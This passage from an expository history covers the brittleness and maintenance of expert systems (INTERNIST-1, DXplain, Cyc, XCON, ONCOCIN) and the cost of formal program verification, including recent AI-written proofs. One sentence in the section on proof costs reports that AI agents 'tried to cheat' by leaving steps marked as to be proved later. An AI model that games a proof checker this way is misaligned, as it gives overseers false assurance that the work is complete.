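The program accepted the leading disease if no rival remained or if the nearest rival was at least 90 points behind, regardless of the leader's own total. So if the patient's real disease had no profile, the procedure couldn't detect that it was missing, and the program could accept the best of the wrong candidates. It also couldn't retract an accepted diagnosis when later findings contradicted it, which nonmonotonic logics were designed to allow.

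Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an invited expert reasons from a patient's record before a pathologist gives the answer. They went through 42 cases from 1969 and rejected every one with a major diagnosis that the program had no profile for, which left 19. This didn't surprise them, because they estimated that the program covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

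| In 19 cases with 43 major diagnoses | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

This is a good result for such a crude scoring scheme, but it covers only patients whose diseases were all in the program. A doctor would also have to diagnose the other 23.

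Another 500 profiles would not have fixed the mistakes on the 19 either. The most common mistake, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Low blood potassium can help bring on a brain disorder that accompanies liver failure. INTERNIST-1 treated one patient's low potassium as a result of that disorder, so it did not search for another cause of the low potassium. In another patient, it couldn't tell whether a mass pressing on the stomach came from the pancreas or the liver, and diagnosed a liver tumour instead of pancreatitis. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

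By the 1990s doctors could buy diagnostic programs. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients for the test. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs, and none did best on every measure.

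Massachusetts General Hospital still uses DXplain, which has more than 2,680 disease profiles. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared it with the March 2024 versions of two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They used 36 cases that were, as far as they could tell, unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on the answers. Each system could list 25 possible diagnoses. With laboratory results included, the right one appeared on DXplain's list in 26 cases (72%), ChatGPT's in 23 (64%) and Gemini's in 21 (58%). Without laboratory results, the figures were 20, 15 and 14. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't support the headline of Mass General Brigham's press release, *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI*. DXplain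 also had more human help. Physicians picked out the findings in each case and two of DXplain's developers translated them into its vocabulary, whereas the language models were given the plain text.

DXplain had a profile for all 36 diagnoses, whereas missing profiles had removed 23 cases from the INTERNIST-1 test. It still failed to list nine of the diagnoses in any version of the test. The profile of one blood disease lacked a finding that the patient had. Another patient had a torn aorta and three weeks of chest pain, and the profile gave too much weight to such a long illness as evidence against a tear. A patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic signs and a clear scan. These patients were exceptions to the profiles of their diseases. The developers can at least find the missing or mistaken entry and correct it, which nobody can do in the same way with a language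 model.

Language models have improved a great deal since March 2024. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text questions drawn from the series of cases once used to test INTERNIST-1. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 76% right, and CaBot, which gives o3 a literature search, got 81%. The questions cover more than diagnosis, so the scores aren't comparable with DXplain's 72%.

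A harder trial used referral letters for 72 patients who remained undiagnosed after extensive tests. CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, named the specific disease or gene in 46 (64%). For most of these patients, however, the answer counted as correct was only the leading hypothesis of the specialists who reviewed the records. In a subset of 26 cases where the letter didn't mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in 8 (31%).

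*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reports on MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that debate a case and choose the next question or test. According to PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, it scored 83% on 304 hard published cases, while general physicians who could consult reference works scored 36%. On 325 emergency department histories, the scores were 80% and 47%. The doctors worked alone, without specialists, and both they and MAI-DxO worked from written records of solved cases rather than with patients.

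So coverage is no longer the main problem, but it is still difficult to keep considering unusual explanations. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request each piece of information. Weighing alternative diagnoses, which patients who don't fit the usual pattern depend on, was every model's weakest skill. The models averaged 44% on it, compared with 67% on the diagnosis itself.

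### Cyc

Doctors who meet an odd case can fall back on what everybody knows about bodies, objects and people. In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write such knowledge down in logic. McDermott argued in *A critique of pure reason* (1987) that the effort was going badly because too little of everyday thinking is deduction. Douglas Lenat thought the problem was that people hadn't written down enough knowledge.

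Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. He often described a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given the details of a rusty old car. A program that included the fact that cars aren't alive would not make that mistake. Cyc was meant to hold the millions of such facts that specialists never mention, so that expert systems built on it would fail less abruptly.

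Work on Cyc continued past Lenat's death in 2023. It is estimated to have produced roughly 30 million facts and rules, and to have taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Its builders soon found that rules conflicted, because statements that are true in one setting can contradict statements that are true in another. For example, vampires don't exist, but in fiction Dracula is a vampire. The builders gave up on keeping the whole system consistent and divided it into thousands of contexts, each of which only had to be consistent with itself. Someone then has to decide which context applies, which itself requires common sense.

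Cyc had few outside tests for a project of its size. In 1994 the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited with a list of everyday questions and found that Cyc lacked much of the knowledge it needed to answer even simple ones. About ten years later, in a trial called Project Halo, three teams encoded some 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and tested their programs on an exam modelled on the one American schoolchildren take for college credit. The results were respectable, but Cycorp's entry finished behind two competitors that had no comparable store of common sense. Cycorp did sell working applications, including one that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. These results don't rule out that a larger Cyc would have worked, but after four decades there was no public evidence that Cyc had overcome brittleness.

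### The British Nationality Act

Legislation looks like a better subject for rules, since its drafters have already written down the conditions and most of the exceptions. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which turned much of the 1981 Act into rules that a computer could run. In simplified form, one of them is:

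Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country.

The Act also presumes that an abandoned newborn found in the country meets the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". The program, which used backward chaining like MYCIN, handled this as a default. It concluded that the baby was a citizen if it could not prove the contrary, and withdrew the conclusion if somebody later traced the parents. Default reasoning caused no difficulty here because Parliament had said which way to presume, whereas nobody had specified a presumption in the gun example.

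Critics objected that legal terms have no fixed boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people can argue about bicycles and roller skates, and a court has to decide. The legal scholar Philip Leith argued in 1986 that programming the law was a fundamental error because a statute has no settled meaning until judges interpret it. The Nationality Act also contains such terms, including the requirement that an applicant for naturalisation be "of good character".

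Sergot and his colleagues knew this, and had chosen the Act partly because it had relatively few such terms. They replied that a program can ask the user whether someone is of good character, instead of defining the term, and then work out what follows if the answer is yes. Where past decisions provide guidance, someone can add them as further rules. They thought a runnable version of a law could help its drafters see unintended consequences, and they weren't proposing to replace judges.

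That defence of the program is sound, but it limits what the program can guarantee. The program can show that citizenship follows from the Act, as the programmers interpreted it, together with the answers the user typed in. The correctness of those answers is a domain assumption, and in contested cases most of the dispute is about them. In naturalisation cases the program could not settle the outcome even with correct answers, because the Act lets the Home Secretary refuse an applicant who meets every condition.

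## Keeping a rule base correct as its subject changed

A rule base for configuring a manufacturer's computers becomes incorrect unless somebody updates it as fast as the manufacturer brings out new parts. Digital Equipment Corporation had to do this for XCON, one of the best-known commercial expert systems of the 1980s.

Digital let customers configure a VAX-11 computer from a long list of options, so most orders were unique. A typical machine had about 90 components. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined incompatible parts, so staff checked every order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs. In December 1978, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott of the Yale shooting problem), took up the problem. He called his program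 R1, and Digital called it XCON.

### How the rules fired

XCON worked in the opposite direction from MYCIN. It started from the customer's order and built up a configuration, a method called forward chaining. A working memory held a description of the order and the partly configured machine. On each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions matched this description and applied one of them. That changed the description, so different rules matched on the next cycle.

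McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) gives an example of a rule, roughly: if the current job is placing modules, the next module is an interface for terminals with no panel space yet, and a suitable backplane (the board that modules plug into) has enough free slots, then start checking for panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible next steps at each.

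When several rules matched, the program preferred the most specific. This let developers add an exception without editing the general rule, but it also meant that a new rule could change what old ones did. Suppose a rule base contains these two invented rules:

- Rule A: if a disk drive needs a place and a cabinet is empty, put the drive in the top slot.
- Rule B: if a drive is in the top slot, add a long cable.

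An engineer learns that a heavy new drive can tip the cabinet over, and adds:

- Rule C: if a disk drive needs a place, a cabinet is empty and the drive is the heavy model, put the drive in the bottom slot.

Rule C has all of A's conditions plus one more, so it fires first. The drive then has a place, and A no longer applies. In effect, rule A now has an exception for the heavy model, although nobody has edited it. Rule B has stopped firing for these drives too. If no other rule supplies a cable for the bottom slot, the machine reaches the customer without one. The engineer would probably have looked at rule A, which covers the same decision, but had no obvious reason to look at B.

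McDermott grouped the rules by subtask, which made such surprises less likely. He reported that adding two large capabilities had required almost no changes to existing rules. That helped, but a rule can have a different effect even if nobody edits it. The rule base also became convoluted within its first year. In 1980, four people spent four person-months rewriting it and cut it from about 750 rules to 500, partly by removing redundant rules and replacing groups of special rules with general ones.

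### Accuracy at launch and afterwards

Digital tested XCON in late 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the output, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten in details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. If each mistake was in a different order, 76% of the configurations were right, just above the 75% that McDermott had committed to. But the developers fixed the faults after every ten orders, so the later orders tested a better program.

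People at Digital expected the figure to reach 90% soon. Instead, between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data typed in, and false alarms. Wrong or missing rules therefore accounted for roughly two-fifths of the reports, or about 16% of all orders. McDermott said this happened because the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders a customer could place.

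One complaint was that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about 20% of the total. Its developers had intended this, but they had misunderstood the requirement. When a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. Checking the rules against one another would not have revealed the mistake. The developers changed XCON to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that needed a missing part.

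A Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, puts XCON's later accuracy at 95–98%, with 80,000 orders processed by 1986. That was a large improvement on 1980, but McDermott never expected perfection. He worried that Digital's managers saw XCON as a program they could one day finish, when they should have seen it as an expert who would keep making occasional mistakes.

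### The work of keeping up

Digital planned for a group of 12 people to look after XCON in its first year, with five working on the rules and three on component data. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), recalls that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. Most of the group were engineers with no background in AI. Digital later set up a programme to train maintainers for its expert systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

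The rule base grew quickly. The figures below for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a secondary history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by the XCON team. The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
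| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The first 250 rules could configure simple orders. The rule base then grew to 750, mostly to handle unusual cases, and McDermott was surprised that these needed so many more rules. New products then required more rules and data. The database described 420 components in September 1979 and, according to KubeDojo, 5,500 by November 1983.

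By 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, or about 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found that the program was becoming harder to change.

Digital therefore began writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". In the old version, the order of the work often depended on which conditions matched. RIME required developers to state which part of the task each rule belonged to and what it did there, such as proposing a step, ruling one out or carrying one out. In the disk-drive example, rules A and C would appear together as rival proposals for the same step. Rule B, which concerns cables, would still be elsewhere. Soloway and colleagues could assess only RIME's potential, because Digital was still writing the new version. Even if RIME had succeeded completely, Digital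 would still have had to change the rules whenever its products changed, although each change would have been easier.

XCON's upkeep may well have been worth the money. The Middlesex page gives a saving of $25 million a year, but doesn't state who calculated it or whether maintenance costs were deducted. McDermott and Polit gave no savings figure in their accounts. If the estimate is roughly right, the savings could have paid for a large maintenance staff. A hundred maintainers at $100,000 a year each, a deliberately high guess, would have cost $10 million a year.

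### Checking rules by machine

In XCON's case, people found most faults by looking at its output. A program can also find some by comparing the rules with one another, before anybody runs a case. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), built such a checker for ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford on patients receiving experimental cancer treatments. It looked for four kinds of fault:

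- conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results;
- redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result;
- subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers every case it applies to;
- missing rules: no rule applies in a situation that needs an answer.

The checker gathered all the rules for the same decision, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. It listed every condition those rules used, made a table of every possible combination of values, and recorded which rules applied to each. Suwa and colleagues describe a check run after somebody had added one rule and deleted another. In that example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan, using three conditions with two values each, which makes eight combinations.

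| Blood counts | Chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after significant radiation? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | first | yes | covered |
| low | first | yes | two rules give the same dose |
| good | first | no | covered by a default rule |
| low | first | no | no rule |
| good | later | yes | covered |
| low | later | yes | two rules give different doses |
| good | later | no | covered by a default rule |
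| low | later | no | no rule |

"Low" here means low enough to call for a smaller dose, and all four faults concern patients with counts that low. In the conflicting row, one rule reduced the dose because of the blood counts and the other did not. A test patient would have exposed the conflict only if someone had happened to choose the right combination.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while building ONCOCIN, and it turned up rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The specialists and knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to understand than a list of rules. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later checker, CHECK, that also looked for rules that lead back to themselves, which can send a program into an endless loop.

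A person still had to judge the results, because only conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules may be harmless in a program that stops at the first rule that applies, but under MYCIN's certainty factors they count the same evidence twice. A combination of conditions that no rule covers may never occur, as with the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give as examples in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1984).

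### A complete table with wrong doses

Suppose the dose of a drug depends on a patient's white-cell count (normal, slightly low, low or very low), kidney function (normal, slightly reduced, reduced or failing) and treatment cycle (first, second, third or later). Three conditions with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A doctor supplies two rules:

- If the white-cell count is very low, withhold the drug.
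- If the kidneys are failing, give half the dose.

Each rule fixes one condition and leaves the other two open, so it covers 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The rules conflict in the four combinations that have both a very low count and failing kidneys. Together the rules cover 16 + 16 − 4 = 28 of the 64 combinations, which leaves 36 without a rule.

The doctor decides that withholding the drug takes priority, and adds a default rule to give everybody else the full dose. Each of the 64 combinations now has exactly one answer, so a checker reports no more problems. But the default also gives the full dose to patients whose kidney function is reduced but not failing, and some of them may need less. The default removed the warning about these patients before anybody had considered them. Half the dose may also be too much for a patient with failing kidneys. The checker can't detect this because it compares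 the rules with each other, not with the drug's effects.

The right dose may also depend on liver function. The ONCOCIN checker took its columns from the conditions used in existing rules, so a condition that everyone had forgotten would never appear in the table. Two patients in the same row could then need different doses. Adding liver function, again with four values, would increase the table to 256 combinations, and someone would have to reconsider the dose for each one.

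*Expert System Verification and Validation*, a survey of the field, cites a definition of verification as "building the system right". A clean table is evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the doses suit the patients, which is a medical question. ONCOCIN was better placed than most expert systems because its rules followed written treatment plans, so developers could compare the rules with something outside the program. But the plans were experimental, and doctors were collecting patient data to find out how well the treatments worked.

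### What happened to the early commercial systems

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a catalogue from 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been dropped, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that many of the expert systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, the company could not manage the change from development to maintenance, or its priorities shifted. Bad advice and high costs did not account for these short lives. *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) also emphasises users' attitudes, the choice of specialists and the effect on people's jobs, along with whether the tools suit the problem.

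This finding counts against the idea that most of these systems were abandoned because they were brittle. It doesn't show how accurate they were, since a program can meet its owner's technical targets and still make mistakes. The survey would also be more informative with a survival rate for ordinary business software of the same age, because companies abandon plenty of that too.

Two of Gill's reasons, the loss of developers and the difficult move to maintenance, are partly technical. Digital could afford a year-long handover and a training programme of about the same length. A smaller company might have had one person who understood how its 500 rules affected one another. If that person left, managers would have recorded a staffing problem, but the replacement would have had to work out how changing each rule affected the others.

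## How programs are proved correct and what the proofs cost

Unlike XCON's maintainers, a programmer who takes over a formally verified program has a written argument for why it works and a tool that rejects any change that breaks the argument. For decades this argument cost far more to produce than the program, so few organisations tried. In 2026 AI models began to write such proofs in bulk, which removed much of the cost, but not all.

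### Hoare's division program

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare used a program that divides one whole number by another with nothing but subtraction. The number to divide is x and the divisor is y. The program keeps what is left of x in r, and counts the subtractions in q:

r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

A specification for this program has two halves. The precondition is what must be true before the program runs, here that x is at least 0 and y is greater than 0. The postcondition is what must be true afterwards, here that x = q·y + r and that r is at least 0 but smaller than y. That is simply what "quotient and remainder" means. People now usually write the claim as

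{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true and the program C runs and finishes, then Q is true.

For x = 17 and y = 5, the program does this:

| Moment | q | r | q·5 + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| After one pass | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| After two passes | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| After three passes | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The loop stops because 2 is less than 5, and the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

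This run is only a test, and it covers one pair of numbers. The last column is the key to covering them all, because it never changes. A statement that is true when a loop begins and stays true after every pass is a loop invariant, and here the invariant is that x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start. With q = 0 and r = x, it reads x = 0·y + x, and x is at least 0 by the precondition.
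2. Each pass preserves it. The new values are q + 1 and r − y, and (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + r, which was already equal to x. The new r is still at least 0, because the loop only runs when y ≤ r.
3. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r is smaller than y. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.

Hoare turned this pattern into a general rule. If the body of a loop preserves I whenever the loop's condition B is true, then a loop that starts with I true ends with I true and B false.

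None of this shows that the loop ends. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 for ever and the invariant stays true throughout. Proving that the loop ends takes a separate argument. Because the precondition requires y > 0, r drops by at least 1 on every pass. It can't go below 0, so there can be at most x passes.

Checking the three steps takes only school algebra, which a computer can do easily. Finding the invariant is harder. "r ≥ 0" is also true throughout, but it is too weak to prove anything about the quotient. "q is at most 3" is true when the program divides 17 by 5 but false when it divides 170 by 5. The right invariant is easy to see for a two-line loop, but an operating system keeps hundreds of tables that have to agree with one another, and its invariants can take longer to work out than its code.

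### Refinement

Large proofs usually go through intermediate versions of the program. A detailed version refines a more abstract one if the abstract version allows everything the detailed version can do. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs). A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved it correct in 2009 using the proof assistant Isabelle.

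The seL4 team wrote the kernel at three levels. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. In the executable specification, it picks a ready program with the highest priority. The C code does the same, using arrays and pointers for speed. The proof had to show that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one.

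To prove a refinement, people first define which abstract state a corresponds to which concrete state c, written a ~ c. Then they show, for every possible step:

if a ~ c and c → c′, then there is an a′ such that a → a′ and a′ ~ c′

Whenever the concrete version takes a step, the abstract version could have taken a matching step. If the two versions also start in matching states, every state the concrete version reaches matches one the abstract version could reach. The C code therefore can't do anything the abstract scheduler can't do, so engineers can examine the short abstract description instead of the longer C code.

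CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built at the French institute Inria, applies the same idea to translation. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and CompCert's proof shows that the machine code behaves only in ways the source program allows. The translation takes more than a dozen passes, each with its own proof, and these proofs combine into one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert as among the first big successes in software verification, because it showed that a realistic, optimising compiler could be verified.

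### Why nobody can automate all of it

Suppose a tool could decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Take any program P that prints nothing, and write a new program that runs P and then prints "done". The new program meets the specification "never print 'done'" only if P runs for ever. So the tool could find out whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no procedure can do this for all programs. (If one existed, somebody could write a program that asks the procedure about itself and then does the opposite.)

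People can still prove particular programs correct, as Hoare did, but no automatic tool can settle every case. A tool may run forever, raise false alarms, accept only restricted kinds of program, or need a person's help, typically to supply an invariant. The limit applies to AI models too. When a model fails to find a proof, the program may be wrong, or the model may have missed a proof that exists.

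Model checking avoids Turing's result because its models are finite, but they can have too many states to check, which is called the state explosion problem. Each bit of memory is either 0 or 1, so a model with n bits has up to 2ⁿ states. At a billion states a second, a checker would take 13 days to cover every state of a model with 50 bits and 585 years for one with 64 bits. A kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits. These times assume that the checker has to visit every possible state, but most programs never reach most of them.

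Good techniques let engineers check much larger models. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues described whole sets of states with compact diagrams instead of listing them one at a time, and checked models with more than 10²⁰ states. The diagrams stay compact only if the states follow some regular pattern, so the method suits some designs much better than others. Engineers can also leave detail out of the model, but then they must argue that the detail didn't matter.

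Testing Hoare's program on every pair of 32-bit numbers x and y would take about 2⁶⁴ runs, but the three-step proof by invariant is the same length for numbers of any size.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The two projects published detailed accounts of their labour.

| | seL4, 2009 | CompCert, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | 8,700 lines of C | about 5,900 lines defining the compiler |
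| Size of the formal work | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 42,000 lines of Rocq (then named Coq), compiler included |
| Effort | about 20 person-years, of which 11 went on the seL4 proof itself and 9 on tools and libraries | about 3 person-years |

The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took 11, five times as much, even excluding the work of building the tools. About 8 of those 11 went into linking the abstract specification to the executable one, which required establishing the kernel's invariants. Linking the executable specification to the C took less than 3. The team expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take only about 6 person-years, since the tools now existed.

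A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so a team can complete several in one calendar year. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for the seL4 proof and six for CompCert's, as if these were calendar years. But the seL4 team finished within about five years. The figure of six for CompCert matches later counts of person-years, made after the compiler had grown and its formal development had reached about 100,000 lines.

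In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, including members of the seL4 team, studied how the effort of proof grows. They examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results), with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large verification projects. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement proved, counting the definitions it relied on. The same group had earlier found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, so a statement twice as large needs about four times the work.

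The square law applies to single statements, so a program twice as long does not necessarily take four times the effort to verify. Much of the skill in verification lies in dividing a system so that no statement depends on too much at once. The law also explains why software with many interacting parts took so much effort to verify. If one function can change data that fifty others use, a statement about that function has to include much of what the others rely on.

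Verification projects therefore chose carefully which programs to verify. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography That Is Provably Secure* (2019) describes EverCrypt, a library of encryption code that researchers at Microsoft, Inria and Carnegie Mellon began in 2016 and released in 2019. They chose cryptography rather than something like a web browser because it is critical to security and already mathematical, so they could define exactly what the code should do.

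Early language models helped only a little. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (January 2024) reported on Baldur, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google that had a model write a whole proof, ran a checker on it, and gave the model the error message if the check failed. Combined with an older tool, Baldur proved nearly 66% of the theorems it tried. That was good for its time, but a kernel has not been proved correct if a third of the lemmas in its proof are missing.

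### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof holds for one version of a program. Suppose a programmer speeds up Hoare's loop by subtracting 10·y from r and adding 10 to q at each step while r is large enough. The invariant still holds, because (q + 10)·y + (r − 10·y) equals q·y + r, but somebody has to prove the new step. On a real machine, 10·y may also be too big to store even when y isn't. Ruling out this overflow may require a new precondition or another test in the program, even though the speed-up is only one line of code.

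When the seL4 team added a system call that bundled a short sequence of existing ones, the design and code took a day and repairing the proof took less than a person-week. Changes that didn't affect the kernel's visible behaviour took even less work, while a large feature that interacted with many parts of the kernel took far more.

Proofs can also break when nobody has touched the code. Quentin Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-handling code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The unchanged code was still correct, but the newest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Such tools search for proofs using rules of thumb, and some old searches fail when the vendor improves the rules. Ochem knew he had to find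 the failing checks, allow the prover more time and add hints, but he put it off for years because he could not justify spending several days on code he already knew was right.

Ochem eventually gave the job to an AI agent, and found that it worked well partly because the code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof. He sells tools, so he has a commercial interest, but his explanation makes sense because the agent had a precise goal and a prover to check whether it had met that goal.

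The upkeep also has a benefit, because developers can learn of a problem from a broken proof, whereas XCON's maintainers had to wait for a factory to complain. The verification company Cryspen helped the messaging app Signal with new code meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that the proofs, which cover only the core of this code, run automatically whenever a developer changes it. If the change could make the program stop with an error, the developer finds out before users do.

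### How proofs became cheap

Proof writing suits language models unusually well because a proof assistant mechanically accepts or rejects each attempt. A model can fail a hundred times and still end up with a correct proof. If the same model were writing ordinary code, a person or a good set of tests would have to identify the correct attempt.

Several results from 2026 give estimates of how much time AI saves in proving programs correct. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the Lean proof assistant, reported that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The proof was 39,000 lines long, close to the size of the original CompCert, and took 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, so Claude made the work four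 or five times faster. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired proofs after changes, while Sergey still had to find new strategies where the usual ones failed.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that using AI agents to prove encryption code written in Rust correct from scratch costs a few dollars per line of code on average, though this varied widely with the algorithm and the model. The researchers also compared three models on seven hard proofs, each of which they thought would take a person hours and hundreds of lines. The agents' proofs were longer than human ones but mostly manageable. More than half of the proof text belonged to theorems with proofs of under 100 lines, and the longest proof ran to about 1,100. The models still tried to cheat. The proof assistant, Lean, catches most of this, but it lets an author mark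 a step as "to be proved later", so somebody has to check that no such marks remain.

If a person-year costs $200,000, the 11 person-years spent on the seL4 proof cost $2.2 million, or about $250 per line of C. A few dollars per line is about a hundredth of that. Encryption routines are easier to specify than a kernel and have fewer interacting parts, so this comparison overstates how much machines have cut the cost of proof. But even if proving a kernel cost ten times as much per line as proving encryption code, it would still cost far less than it did in 2009.

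In November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reported that coding agents working in parallel had moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Few people would previously have paid to move a verified compiler to another proof assistant. The result is strong evidence about the work needed to maintain a proof, but it does not measure the work needed to invent CompCert, because the agents started from a finished proof with every definition and intermediate result in place.

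### Crash-freedom in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes work with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Developers write a small test that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to one entry point in the library, such as the function that opens an image. Fuzzing takes little effort and finds many bugs, but like any testing it only samples the possible inputs.

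РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes how Claude turned each existing fuzz test into a mathematical specification, then wrote a proof that the library meets it. Rocq checked the proofs independently. They cover compiled RISC-V code, so they do not depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. If Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version correct.

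EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs of a narrow property. For 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). In Hoare's terms, the size limit is the precondition and the normal exit is the postcondition. The property doesn't cover whether the output is correct, so an image decoder that turned every photograph grey could satisfy it.

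Crashes and memory errors are still worth ruling out, since attackers use them to take control of machines. The bugs Claude found along the way are good evidence that the proofs caught errors fuzzing had missed. One was in an image decoder and took an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, which fuzzers rarely try. In another, a counter could fall below zero during decompression, so that the program wrote outside its permitted memory. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

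Press accounts disagree on the total length of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) implies about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Length was a fair measure of effort when people wrote the proofs, but it is a poor one now that a model writes them. A proof about machine code has to deal with every instruction, and there is no reason for a model's proof to be short, so the difference in length doesn't mean that an image decoder is four times as hard to verify as a kernel.

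According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the cost considerably, which suggests that the cost is still substantial. People did less work than usual on the specifications because the libraries' developers had already done much of it when they wrote their fuzz tests. All 239 entry points used one template, "this test never crashes". Proving that each library gives the right output would have required a separate specification for each.

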